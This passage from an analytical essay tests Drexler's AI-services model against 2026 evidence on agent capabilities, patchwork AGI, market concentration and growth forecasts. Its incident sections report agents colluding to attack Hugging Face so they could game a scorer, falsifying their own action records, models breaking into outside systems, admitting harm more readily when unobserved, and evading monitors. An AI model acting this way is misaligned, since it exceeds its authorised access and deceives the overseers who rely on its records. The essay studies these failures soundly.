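But the parts of a compound system may all be the same general model with different instructions. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, analyse scientific data and test websites. Drexler had expected different systems to do these jobs. He now says that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. That describes the coordinating agent fairly, but it would also fit almost any use of a general model. His prediction about how developers would organise work has held up much better than his prediction that each system would have only the skills it needed. There is still some room for specialised models, because businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

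### Longer tasks and personal agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave this as about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

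Time horizons may also overstate what models can do in an ordinary workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A long task can still be bounded. A builder who spends three days fitting a kitchen has a clear job and a fixed price. But more happens between human decisions when a task is longer. If a manager approves only the initial plan, a model with a 12-hour horizon may make every later choice in a job that would take a person a day and a half.

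Models remain weaker at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gives people a good reason to keep choosing the plans themselves, as Drexler wants. But his architecture also relies on AI critics to judge plans, and these results suggest the critics may be less capable than the systems they check.

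Personal agents depart further from Drexler's model. Tomašev and colleagues describe products ranging from automated routines for a single job to general-purpose personal assistants, and OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra partly for everyday chores such as organizing a calendar.

An agent that looks after someone's affairs has an ongoing job. It acts over long periods on open-ended wishes, and people who buy it to save time will not want to approve every step. The appearance of such products fits Branwen's prediction that customers would prefer systems that act. These products still fall short of unified agents, because their aims are the user's and the user can disconnect them.

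### General ability from a network of limited agents

Tomašev and colleagues accept much of Drexler's picture and draw a more worrying conclusion from it. Their "patchwork" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. Agents with different skills would pass tasks to one another until the network could do almost anything a person can. Tomašev and colleagues credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea.

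Unlike Drexler's architecture, which somebody designs, a patchwork of agents could form by accident. A better coordinating program might suddenly connect existing agents, or agents might buy skills from one another in a market. People could also be part of the network. In one version, the network sets the objectives and hires human experts for narrow jobs, which reverses the roles in Drexler's power grid example.

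Companies test individual models, so people might not notice if a group of agents gained abilities that none of its members had. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise warns that checking each agent does not amount to checking the whole system.

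As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market for agents. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and might have to deposit money that it forfeits for bad conduct. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. They think such a network could be easier to govern than a single general system, since supervisors can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than reasoning inside one model. They admit that a capable network might make more decisions than human reviewers could handle.

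Tomašev and colleagues expected a patchwork of agents partly because most models at the time had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, so combining agents was an obvious way to do more. That reason has since weakened, because models that can manage much longer tasks alone need less help. Tomašev and colleagues also agree with Drexler less than they seem to. They count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies coordinate easily, whereas Drexler's safeguards against collusion depend on making coordination hard.

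### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity exercises. Each had one exercise and was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did.

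The exercise designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises had no permitted solution. An agent given one of these could pass only by fooling the automated scorer, and the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also worked hard to evade a check on their methods that OpenAI had never installed.

This exposes a gap in Drexler's argument that bounded tasks do not lead systems to seek resources. Suppose an agent's score is its chance of success minus a small penalty for any extra access it obtains. For a translator, extra access hardly improves the chance of success, so obtaining it lowers the score. But if an agent cannot succeed by permitted means, any access that improves its chance of success by more than the penalty raises the score, even though the task is just as bounded.

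The agents also did not stick to their own tasks. Some risked ruining their own exercise so that others would learn something. One agent, the designated successor to the agent that set up their main message board, sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Together, the agents reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is a small example, within one field, of what the patchwork hypothesis predicts.

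The agents also did not check one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board when the attack began quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their assignment. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Drexler argues that a single honest critic can expose a bad plan, but none of these agents had been assigned to report on the others, because they were meant to be isolated.

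Freezing a model did not stop the group from learning either. The messages remained after the agents that wrote them had finished, and new agents could read them and continue the work. Shah had worried about this kind of external memory.

Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out.

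OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement if it carries over to real work. But Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that Astra often recognises when it is being tested, and that the evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its tests much less useful. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly when researchers told it to try.

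### Single models that exceeded their tasks

An AI system can exceed a bounded task without help from other systems. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, and each model worked alone. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

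In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

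A follow-up experiment supports Drexler's advice to use critics with no memory of the case. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the earlier history, and the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. A monitor that read the original's reasoning missed the incident because it accepted that reasoning. So even a copy may be a useful critic if it sees the evidence without the original's arguments. In tests, Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

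Clear limits helped in some cases. None of the instructions listed which systems the models could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. OpenAI's agents, however, ignored explicit instructions about the permitted method.

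The number of known incidents is a poor measure of the risk. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found only these four cases this severe. But when it recreated an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The behaviour is rare mainly because models rarely encounter such circumstances. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI developers, according to The Decoder, so the problem is not confined to two companies.

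### Whether monitors can rely on what they see

People can correct a plan only if they know what the systems carrying it out have done. In the Hugging Face incident, at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The researchers found only small, obvious tests among these entries, but could not rule out subtler falsification. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but false entries would also mislead a supervisor who relied on the same records.

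A system's own account of its conduct can be unreliable too. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Monitors in an agency architecture would therefore need to check the effects of a system's work directly instead of relying on the system's account.

Large projects use many services, so they need good checks even if misconduct is rare. If each of 100 jobs had an independent 1% chance of misconduct, the chance of at least one case would be about 63%. A critic that caught nine cases in ten would cut the chance of an undetected case to about 10%, but it would hardly help if it missed the kinds of misconduct the workers committed.

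### Whether these systems followed Drexler's design

The two sets of break-ins can be compared with the five features of his model.

| Feature | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | One exercise each, with a permitted method | One exercise each, with no list of permitted targets |
| Bounded resources | Intended isolation, which failed | Intended isolation, which failed |
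| Fixed model | Apparently, but shared messages served as a memory | Apparently |
| Human choice of plans | None during the work | None during the work |
| Separate critics | Scorer did not check methods | Usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off |

Neither company had built an agency architecture, so the incidents do not show that one would fail. Conditions at OpenAI were close to those in which Drexler says collusion is easiest. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, and the agents dealt with one another repeatedly and could see what the others were doing. A defender of his proposal can reasonably argue that he had already warned of this kind of incident.

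The incidents are stronger evidence against relying on bounded tasks alone. Agents with narrow assignments sought access they did not need for any permitted purpose, and some worked for a group that no person had set up. Drexler's definition of a service therefore needs support from the rest of his architecture. Services also need a way to stop when a task is impossible. One of Anthropic's models broke into other systems after it was unable to abort its exercise. Developers could start by letting a system report that it cannot finish and giving it credit for doing so.

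The failures of isolation are harder to excuse as departures from the design. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, and Anthropic believed its models were offline. Any architecture that limits the information each component receives depends on engineers building such barriers correctly, even though the systems may search for gaps. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Drexler proposes adding enough independent checks that no single barrier is critical.

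Neither set of exercises shows much about whether developers will pay for those checks, since a company that wants to test one model has little reason to mix in others. Tomašev and colleagues expect a problem in commercial use because safety checks take computing power and time, so agents without them can undercut agents with them. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but concede that buyers often cannot estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

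## Market data on whether AI provision concentrates

Drexler's argument for services leaves open how many organisations would own them, a question his 2019 report covers in a short section. At the time, many independent companies and universities did AI research, and he saw nothing in automation that would force them to merge. Designing chips and testing prototypes remain separate tasks whether one organisation does both or fifty share them. But he expected automation to favour organisations with private tools and a lot of money. If private tools made progress accelerate steeply, the leader might get so far ahead that nobody else had comparable capabilities.

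Another section of the report, on pooled experience, gives a reason to expect large developers. Cars that send their data to one centre learn faster, and pooling spreads the cost of training over the whole fleet. Pooling also helps with rare faults, because if the developer corrects each fault as soon as one of *N* machines encounters it, each machine has only a one in *N* chance of being the first to encounter it.

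Drexler used this to explain why machines would learn centrally instead of one by one, but the same arithmetic favours big developers over small ones. If one company has a million cars on the road and its rival has 10,000, each of the rival's customers is a hundred times as likely to be the first in their fleet to meet a given fault.

### How many developers a market can support

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Training is very expensive, adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and running it is cheap. The same model can also check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

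Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running each job costs another $1. The average cost per job is then the training cost divided by the number of jobs, plus $1.

| Jobs done | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| 100 million | $11.00 |
| 1 billion | $2.00 |
| 10 billion | $1.10 |

At a price of $1.50, a company with 10 billion jobs could make a profit, while one with 1 billion would lose money. If two companies offered identical models, they would undercut each other until the price reached $1, and neither would recover its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in 2024, when many observers believed leading developers barely covered their running costs.

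Several developers can survive if their models differ enough for customers to pay a markup. Suppose customers buy *Q* jobs a year, divided equally among the developers, and pay *m* dollars above the running cost until a free model catches up after *L* years. If training costs *F*, the number of developers that can break even is at most

*mQL* / *F*.

With a billion jobs a year, a $4 markup and a one-year lead over free models, the market can support four developers. If training costs triple and nothing else changes, it can support only one. If the number of jobs also grows tenfold, it can support 13. Korinek and Vipra likewise expect rising training costs to push the industry towards monopoly and a growing market to push it the other way, and they don't know which effect will be stronger. The formula tends to overstate how many developers the market can support, because extra rivals usually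 reduce the markup.

Open models, which anyone can download, put AI in more hands but make it harder to earn back the cost of training. If they catch up after six months instead of a year, the market in the example can support only two paid developers instead of four, but anyone with suitable computers can then run a model nearly as good as theirs. Training open models therefore depends on sponsors with another reason to pay for it. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. A distributed outcome that relied on open models would last only as long as such sponsors kept releasing them.

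### Whether a leader can pull away

Digital platforms such as social networks also competed fiercely for years, and many companies lost money. Most of them then disappeared, and the survivors made large profits. Korinek and Vipra ask whether AI will follow the same path. One difference is that people join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else signs up. But AI developers have similar economies of scale, and their customers may also be slow to switch.

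Learning from users could also strengthen a leader, since more customers provide more data, which can improve the model and attract more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop with the ratio *η*/*μ*, where *η* measures how strongly use improves the model and *μ* how fast data loses its value. Above a critical ratio, the industry tends towards monopoly even if nobody breaks competition law. The paper argues that developers stayed below the critical ratio when they trained mainly on public text, and cross it as they come to rely on human feedback and synthetic data.

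Korinek and Vipra are less worried about user data, which they don't consider the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the company that is behind, if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. A newcomer may then learn far more from its first million conversations than a leader that already has a billion learns from its next million.

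They take more seriously what they call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory with better AI can use it to build the next model faster. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its rival and its tools make its research 20% faster. After two years it will have done almost 29 months of work at the rival's pace, and its lead will have grown to nearly eight months. The lead will grow more slowly if the rival can copy published results, or if progress becomes much harder near the frontier.

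Drexler's separation of research tools from the systems they produce does not weaken this loop. The loop works just as well when the tools are many bounded services, as long as one company owns them and keeps them private.

### Whether copies of one AI remove the limits on company size

Companies also stop growing because large organisations are hard to run. Managers have to check whether employees are working, departments hide problems from each other, and people pursue promotions in ways that harm the company. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same chief executive, would avoid nearly all of these problems because they could ask one another for information and get honest answers. Companies could then grow far larger, and Dai saw no reason why an economy controlled entirely by a single AI would not be the most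 productive.

A simple model shows how much this depends on removing nearly all the costs. Suppose a company with *n* workers has a fixed cost of $100 million and a coordination cost of *kn* dollars per worker. The total cost per worker is then 100,000,000/*n* + *kn*, which is lowest when *n* is the square root of 100,000,000/*k*. If *k* is $1, the best size is 10,000 workers. Cutting coordination costs by 99% raises the best size tenfold, to 100,000 workers, but it remains finite.

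Shah found Dai's argument compelling for AI systems that are as capable as people and loyal to one person, but he doubted that disloyalty was the only problem. In his experience, employees at large companies struggled mainly because the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand. Copies of an AI would still have to tell one another what they had learned. Dai replied that divisions could run much like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination would clearly help. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims cost companies more than communication does. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

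*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of industries that use AI, supports Dai's emphasis on coordination. In the model, a firm's preferred size for a given mix of members depends on how well they coordinate, not on how competent they are, although this follows partly from one of its assumptions. A company staffed by highly competent AI systems that cooperated no better than people would therefore have no reason to grow larger than today's companies.

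Shah also thought the argument would fail for Drexler's services, because systems trained for different tasks would probably have conflicting aims, much as employees do. Dai agreed, and therefore expected companies to abandon services for a unified AI that wasted less effort.

Developments since 2019 weaken Shah's reply but only partly support Dai's argument. Many services now run on copies of one general model, so a company may get some of the savings Dai described while giving each copy a limited task. Drexler's safeguards against collusion would reduce those savings because they rely on differently trained critic models with access only to the information they need. A company that followed his advice would be safer but harder to coordinate, and a less careful rival could grow larger.

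Even if companies grew very large, one would not necessarily dominate the rest. If every company could buy similar AI systems, all of them could become easier to run, and one would absorb the others only if it had some further advantage, such as much better AI. Shah also expected competition law to stop companies from growing too powerful. Dai pointed out that merger rules are meant to protect competition within a market, so they might not stop a steel monopoly from merging with a shipping monopoly.

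Both took the danger from governments more seriously. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused. Shah asked what the countries would be competing for, since a less efficient country does not go out of business, but he accepted that military rivalry would create competitive pressure. Dai recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and admitted that the example was also a warning against predicting from theory.

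Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, compared the dispute over Drexler's report with an older one about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Economists who study why companies make some things and buy others have mostly concluded that this would not happen even without regulation. A company benefits from making something itself when the work must fit closely with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, buying from a specialist tends to be cheaper.

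Hanson thought that Drexler's critics were making Marx's mistake of assuming that tasks, in this case AI tasks, came in large "lumps" that nobody could divide efficiently. Foundation models have since proved lumpier than Hanson's comparison suggested, because training one model for many tasks saves so much. But most businesses that use these models buy access to them instead of training their own, as his argument would predict. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, AI may also lower barriers to entry and reduce the size a company needs to compete in the industries that use it. A few developers could therefore supply many small firms, which would all depend on them.

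### Competition among developers in 2026

The lead in AI models has changed hands often so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. The top model was expected to beat the fourth in only about 58% of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

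The OECD updated the figures to April 2026 in a policy brief that June. It tracked an "economic frontier" of the best models available at each price and found that models usually stayed on it for only a few months.

| Part of the industry | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Number of developers | 47 in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 |
| Language models | Developers on the economic frontier | 8, up from 2 about three years earlier |
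| Cloud computing | Share of the three largest providers | 74% in 2023 |
| Graphics chips, the main chips for AI | Nvidia's share | 90% in 2023 |

These figures count against the prediction that the first successful developer would shut out the rest, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that learning from users has already tipped the industry towards monopoly. But a developer can reach the economic frontier by offering the best cheap model, so the presence of eight developers there does not mean that eight companies can build the most capable AI. For Drexler's purposes, the most capable AI matters most, because that is where a decisive lead could appear.

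Rankings are also a poor guide to revenue, because customers may stay with a familiar supplier even after a rival overtakes it. Revenue matters because it pays for the next model. At the end of 2023, products from OpenAI and Microsoft that used OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. The OECD notes that more recent market shares are hard to obtain.

Falling prices also suggest competition. The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. These are prices per token, a small unit of text. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so a task can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. For example, if an agent needs ten times as many tokens and the price per token falls by 80%, the task costs twice as much.

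Falling prices don't guarantee that competition will last. Digital platforms also charged little while competing for customers, because each hoped to outlast the others. If the number of developers fell while prices rose, that would be a sign that AI was consolidating in the same way. Neither had happened by April 2026, but the OECD expects the risks to competition to grow.

### Concentration in chips and computing

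Competition among model developers can hide their dependence on the same suppliers. If 47 developers all need chips from one company, that company can decide which of them grow. Free models don't remove this dependence, because they are of limited use to anyone who cannot get the computers to run them. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, report a dramatic increase in the use of open models but still call computing power the most significant bottleneck.

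Large technology companies operate at several of these levels at once. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power and develops models. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, then started developing models that compete with OpenAI's. Korinek and Vipra point out that Microsoft could have used this position to stifle OpenAI. Combining these businesses can also lower costs, because separate suppliers would each add their own markup.

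The scale of investment makes it hard for newcomers to build their own infrastructure. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. A company can still enter by renting computers, if the owners will rent to a competitor.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. A company may win most of a market by being more efficient, and customers may benefit. Competition authorities therefore have good reason not to act on market share alone. But concentration still matters for a distributed outcome, because a company that supplied 90% of the world's advanced AI would have great power over everyone else even if it had won every customer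 fairly and charged low prices.

### Concentration in two countries

The companies that provide AI far outnumber the countries they come from. The OECD reports that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. In 2025, American investment in AI was more than twice that of the other OECD countries.

Where the companies are located matters more to Drexler's proposal than how many there are. A government can regulate, direct or nationalise the companies on its territory, so eight developers in two countries may amount to only two independent powers in a crisis. Two powers might be enough to prevent a single controller, but every other country would depend on one of them for its most capable AI.

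The OECD thinks such countries could still become more productive by using foreign AI, while earning only a small part of the profits from developing it. They would also be exposed to price rises, service interruptions and providers reserving their best models for favoured customers. They resemble Drexler's weaker party, which gains a great deal from abundance but has little control over it.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

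Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leading country could achieve dominance through faster growth alone, without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger, letting the larger country pull away. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

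It illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Suppose that two countries begin with 60% and 40% of world output and don't trade or copy each other's technology. The next table shows what happens to the smaller one.

| World output compared with today | Smaller country's share | Smaller country's output compared with today |
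|---|---|---|
| Same | 40% | Same |
| 10 times | 11% | 2.6 times |
| 100 times | 1.2% | 3 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3 times |

In Drexler's example of an unequal deal, the weaker party receives 10% of a total that has grown a thousandfold and becomes 200 times richer. In this model, the smaller country only triples its output, although it starts with 40% and nobody takes anything from it. A promise not to attack would not prevent this outcome, so an agreement between rivals would have to cover how they share growth as it happens.

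The equation cannot hold forever, since it predicts that output will soon become infinite. Forethought expects a leader to slow down as it approaches the limits of technology, which would let others catch up unless the leader had already claimed the resources of space.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade with one another and grow faster. To outgrow the rest without trade, a country or group of allies would need to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States or China might reach that share through a lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies already have. Cutting off trade would still be costly, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if the economy were doubling every few weeks, a leader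 might accept a short setback in return for lasting dominance.

Forethought finds copying a more convincing objection. Followers can use discoveries that took the leader years of research, as China and Japan did in the 20th century. They can train their own AI on answers from the leader's models, or buy a robot and take it apart. Also, no single country has most of the world's workers or factories. American AI companies would probably sell their services abroad, and their systems would show German workers how to make new robots in German factories. If several of those companies competed, Germany might keep most of the gains, but a single American supplier could charge much more and might keep the gains for itself.

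Competition among companies therefore affects the balance between countries. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance determined to leave authoritarian countries behind.

A single company would find it harder still. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought at first expected the slower rate and considered the scenario unlikely. It later judged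 the scenario more plausible because it thought AI would have improved itself a great deal before the company began to build.

### What a services design leaves to law and ownership

Separate services make it easier to divide control because different organisations can own them. Drexler suggests giving complementary capabilities to several institutions so that they depend on one another and can see what the others are doing. One country might make the chips while another runs the tests that every new model must pass. Someone would have to impose this arrangement or agree to it, since a company that could save money by owning every part would have little reason to choose it. Drexler also notes that governments might prefer to concentrate strong capabilities in one place, where they are easier to control.

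Competition authorities could keep more developers in the market. Korinek and Vipra suggest making it easier for customers to switch, scrutinising exclusive deals between cloud companies and developers, and requiring suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms, as electricity companies often must. Governments could weaken the intelligence feedback loop by making leading laboratories share research results or give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Either measure could also help someone build a dangerous system, and compulsory sharing of user data may conflict with privacy law.

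Ordinary regulation can also make large companies larger. *How Lumpy AI Services?* lists the fixed cost of complying with rules, which a big company can spread over more customers, and taxes that apply to exchanges between companies but not within them. A safety rule that required $50 million of tests for each model would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in sales but would ruin one with $40 million. Governments could avoid this by paying for the tests or applying the rule only to the most capable models.

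Export rules can work against competition policy. If a government broke up its leading AI company, the successors would compete for foreign customers and spread the technology abroad. Restricting those sales could widen the gap between countries even while the domestic market remained competitive. Drexler's proposal needs several powers with their own advanced AI, so competition within one country would not be enough.

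## Growth forecasts and the wait between AI rivalry and abundance

States already compete over AI, but the abundance that Drexler hopes will reconcile them does not exist yet. It could arrive after they have made the decisions it is supposed to influence. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, a thousandfold gain takes ln 1,000 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table also shows when output would reach five times today's level. Beyond that level, the weaker party in Drexler's example gains even with a tenth of the total.

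| Growth in output | Time to fivefold output | Time to thousandfold output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 65 years | 280 years |
| 3.5% a year | 47 years | 201 years |
| 18% a year | 10 years | 42 years |
| 30% a year | 6 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.3 years | 10 years |

A government that discounts future benefits by 5% a year would give a benefit 201 years away 0.006% of its full weight. It would give 28% to one 26 years away and 61% to one ten years away.

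Politicians may look ahead only to the end of their time in office. Over eight years, output would grow by 32% at the 3.5% rate, about eightfold at 30%, and 256-fold with yearly doubling. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, where a failed bid for dominance leaves a country with a tenth of its present holdings, the bid needs an 80% chance of success to be worthwhile without growth and 94% with thousandfold growth. A leader who counted only the next eight years would need 93% with yearly doubling and 88% at 30% growth, but only 81% at 3.5%, so slow growth would hardly deter such a leader.

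But tenfold growth would already give rivals a reason for restraint. It raises the threshold to 89%, which provides more than half of the extra deterrence of a thousandfold gain. Drexler's argument depends more on how soon tenfold growth arrives than on whether growth eventually reaches a thousandfold.

### What economists and AI researchers forecast

Most economists expect AI to change growth only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of 2026's advances in AI. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5%, with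 a range of 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that electrification and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and factories take years to build.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes seriously the possibility of explosive growth, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. Its main argument is that an economy can invest in more machines but can't manufacture more people. If AI could do people's work, investment would also add AI workers, who would produce more output to invest.

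In one simple model with no new technology, growth passes 30% a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. At an estimated cost of $15,000, this requires an investment rate of about 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country. If matching a human brain takes ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

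Erdil and Besiroglu then examined nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and people's preference for human services. They gave five of these a 10–33% chance each of preventing explosive growth and the other four a 1–10% chance each. If the objections were independent, with a 20% chance for each of the five and 5% for each of the four, the chance that all nine failed would be only 27%. But they thought the objections would tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. They concluded that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

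They also estimated that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. If land were a strict limit, a thousandfold gain would require roughly ten times as much output from each square kilometre, even after people had built on nearly all habitable land.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why growth might accelerate slowly. In their model, tasks are "weak links" because each is necessary and extra output from one is a poor substitute for another. If machines take over tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy and do them with unlimited productivity, output grows by a factor of

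(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With *σ* at 0.3, automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, raises output by only 18%.

This formula assumes that people stay in their current jobs. If *σ* is 0.3 and machines take over 90% of tasks, output rises 2.7-fold. If all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, output rises about 27-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such movement in one of their models, which partly explains why they are more optimistic. Drexler's full thousandfold gain would still require automating almost everything or further progress in the tasks that people still do.

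Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the result shows how much growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

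In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one field speeds up research in others. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario between these extremes, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh. AI takes over all work in 20 years, and growth rises steadily from 2% to 18% a year. Output would then be nearly seven times today's level by 2045 but would not reach a thousand times today's level until the mid-2070s.

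None of these forecasts gives a date for the technologies Drexler's case depends on. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that hardly anyone has estimated how long a workforce of capable AI systems would take to develop a given physical technology. It also argues that GDP is a poor guide to such dates, since a country could build a new missile defence during a year of modest growth, or grow tenfold without learning how to build one.

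### Why factories may lag behind AI

Computing power is already growing fast enough to produce a thousandfold gain within a decade. Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, quarterly additions would be a thousand times larger in seven and a half years. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

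This growth is harder to sustain as it becomes more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much power as New York State, and capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

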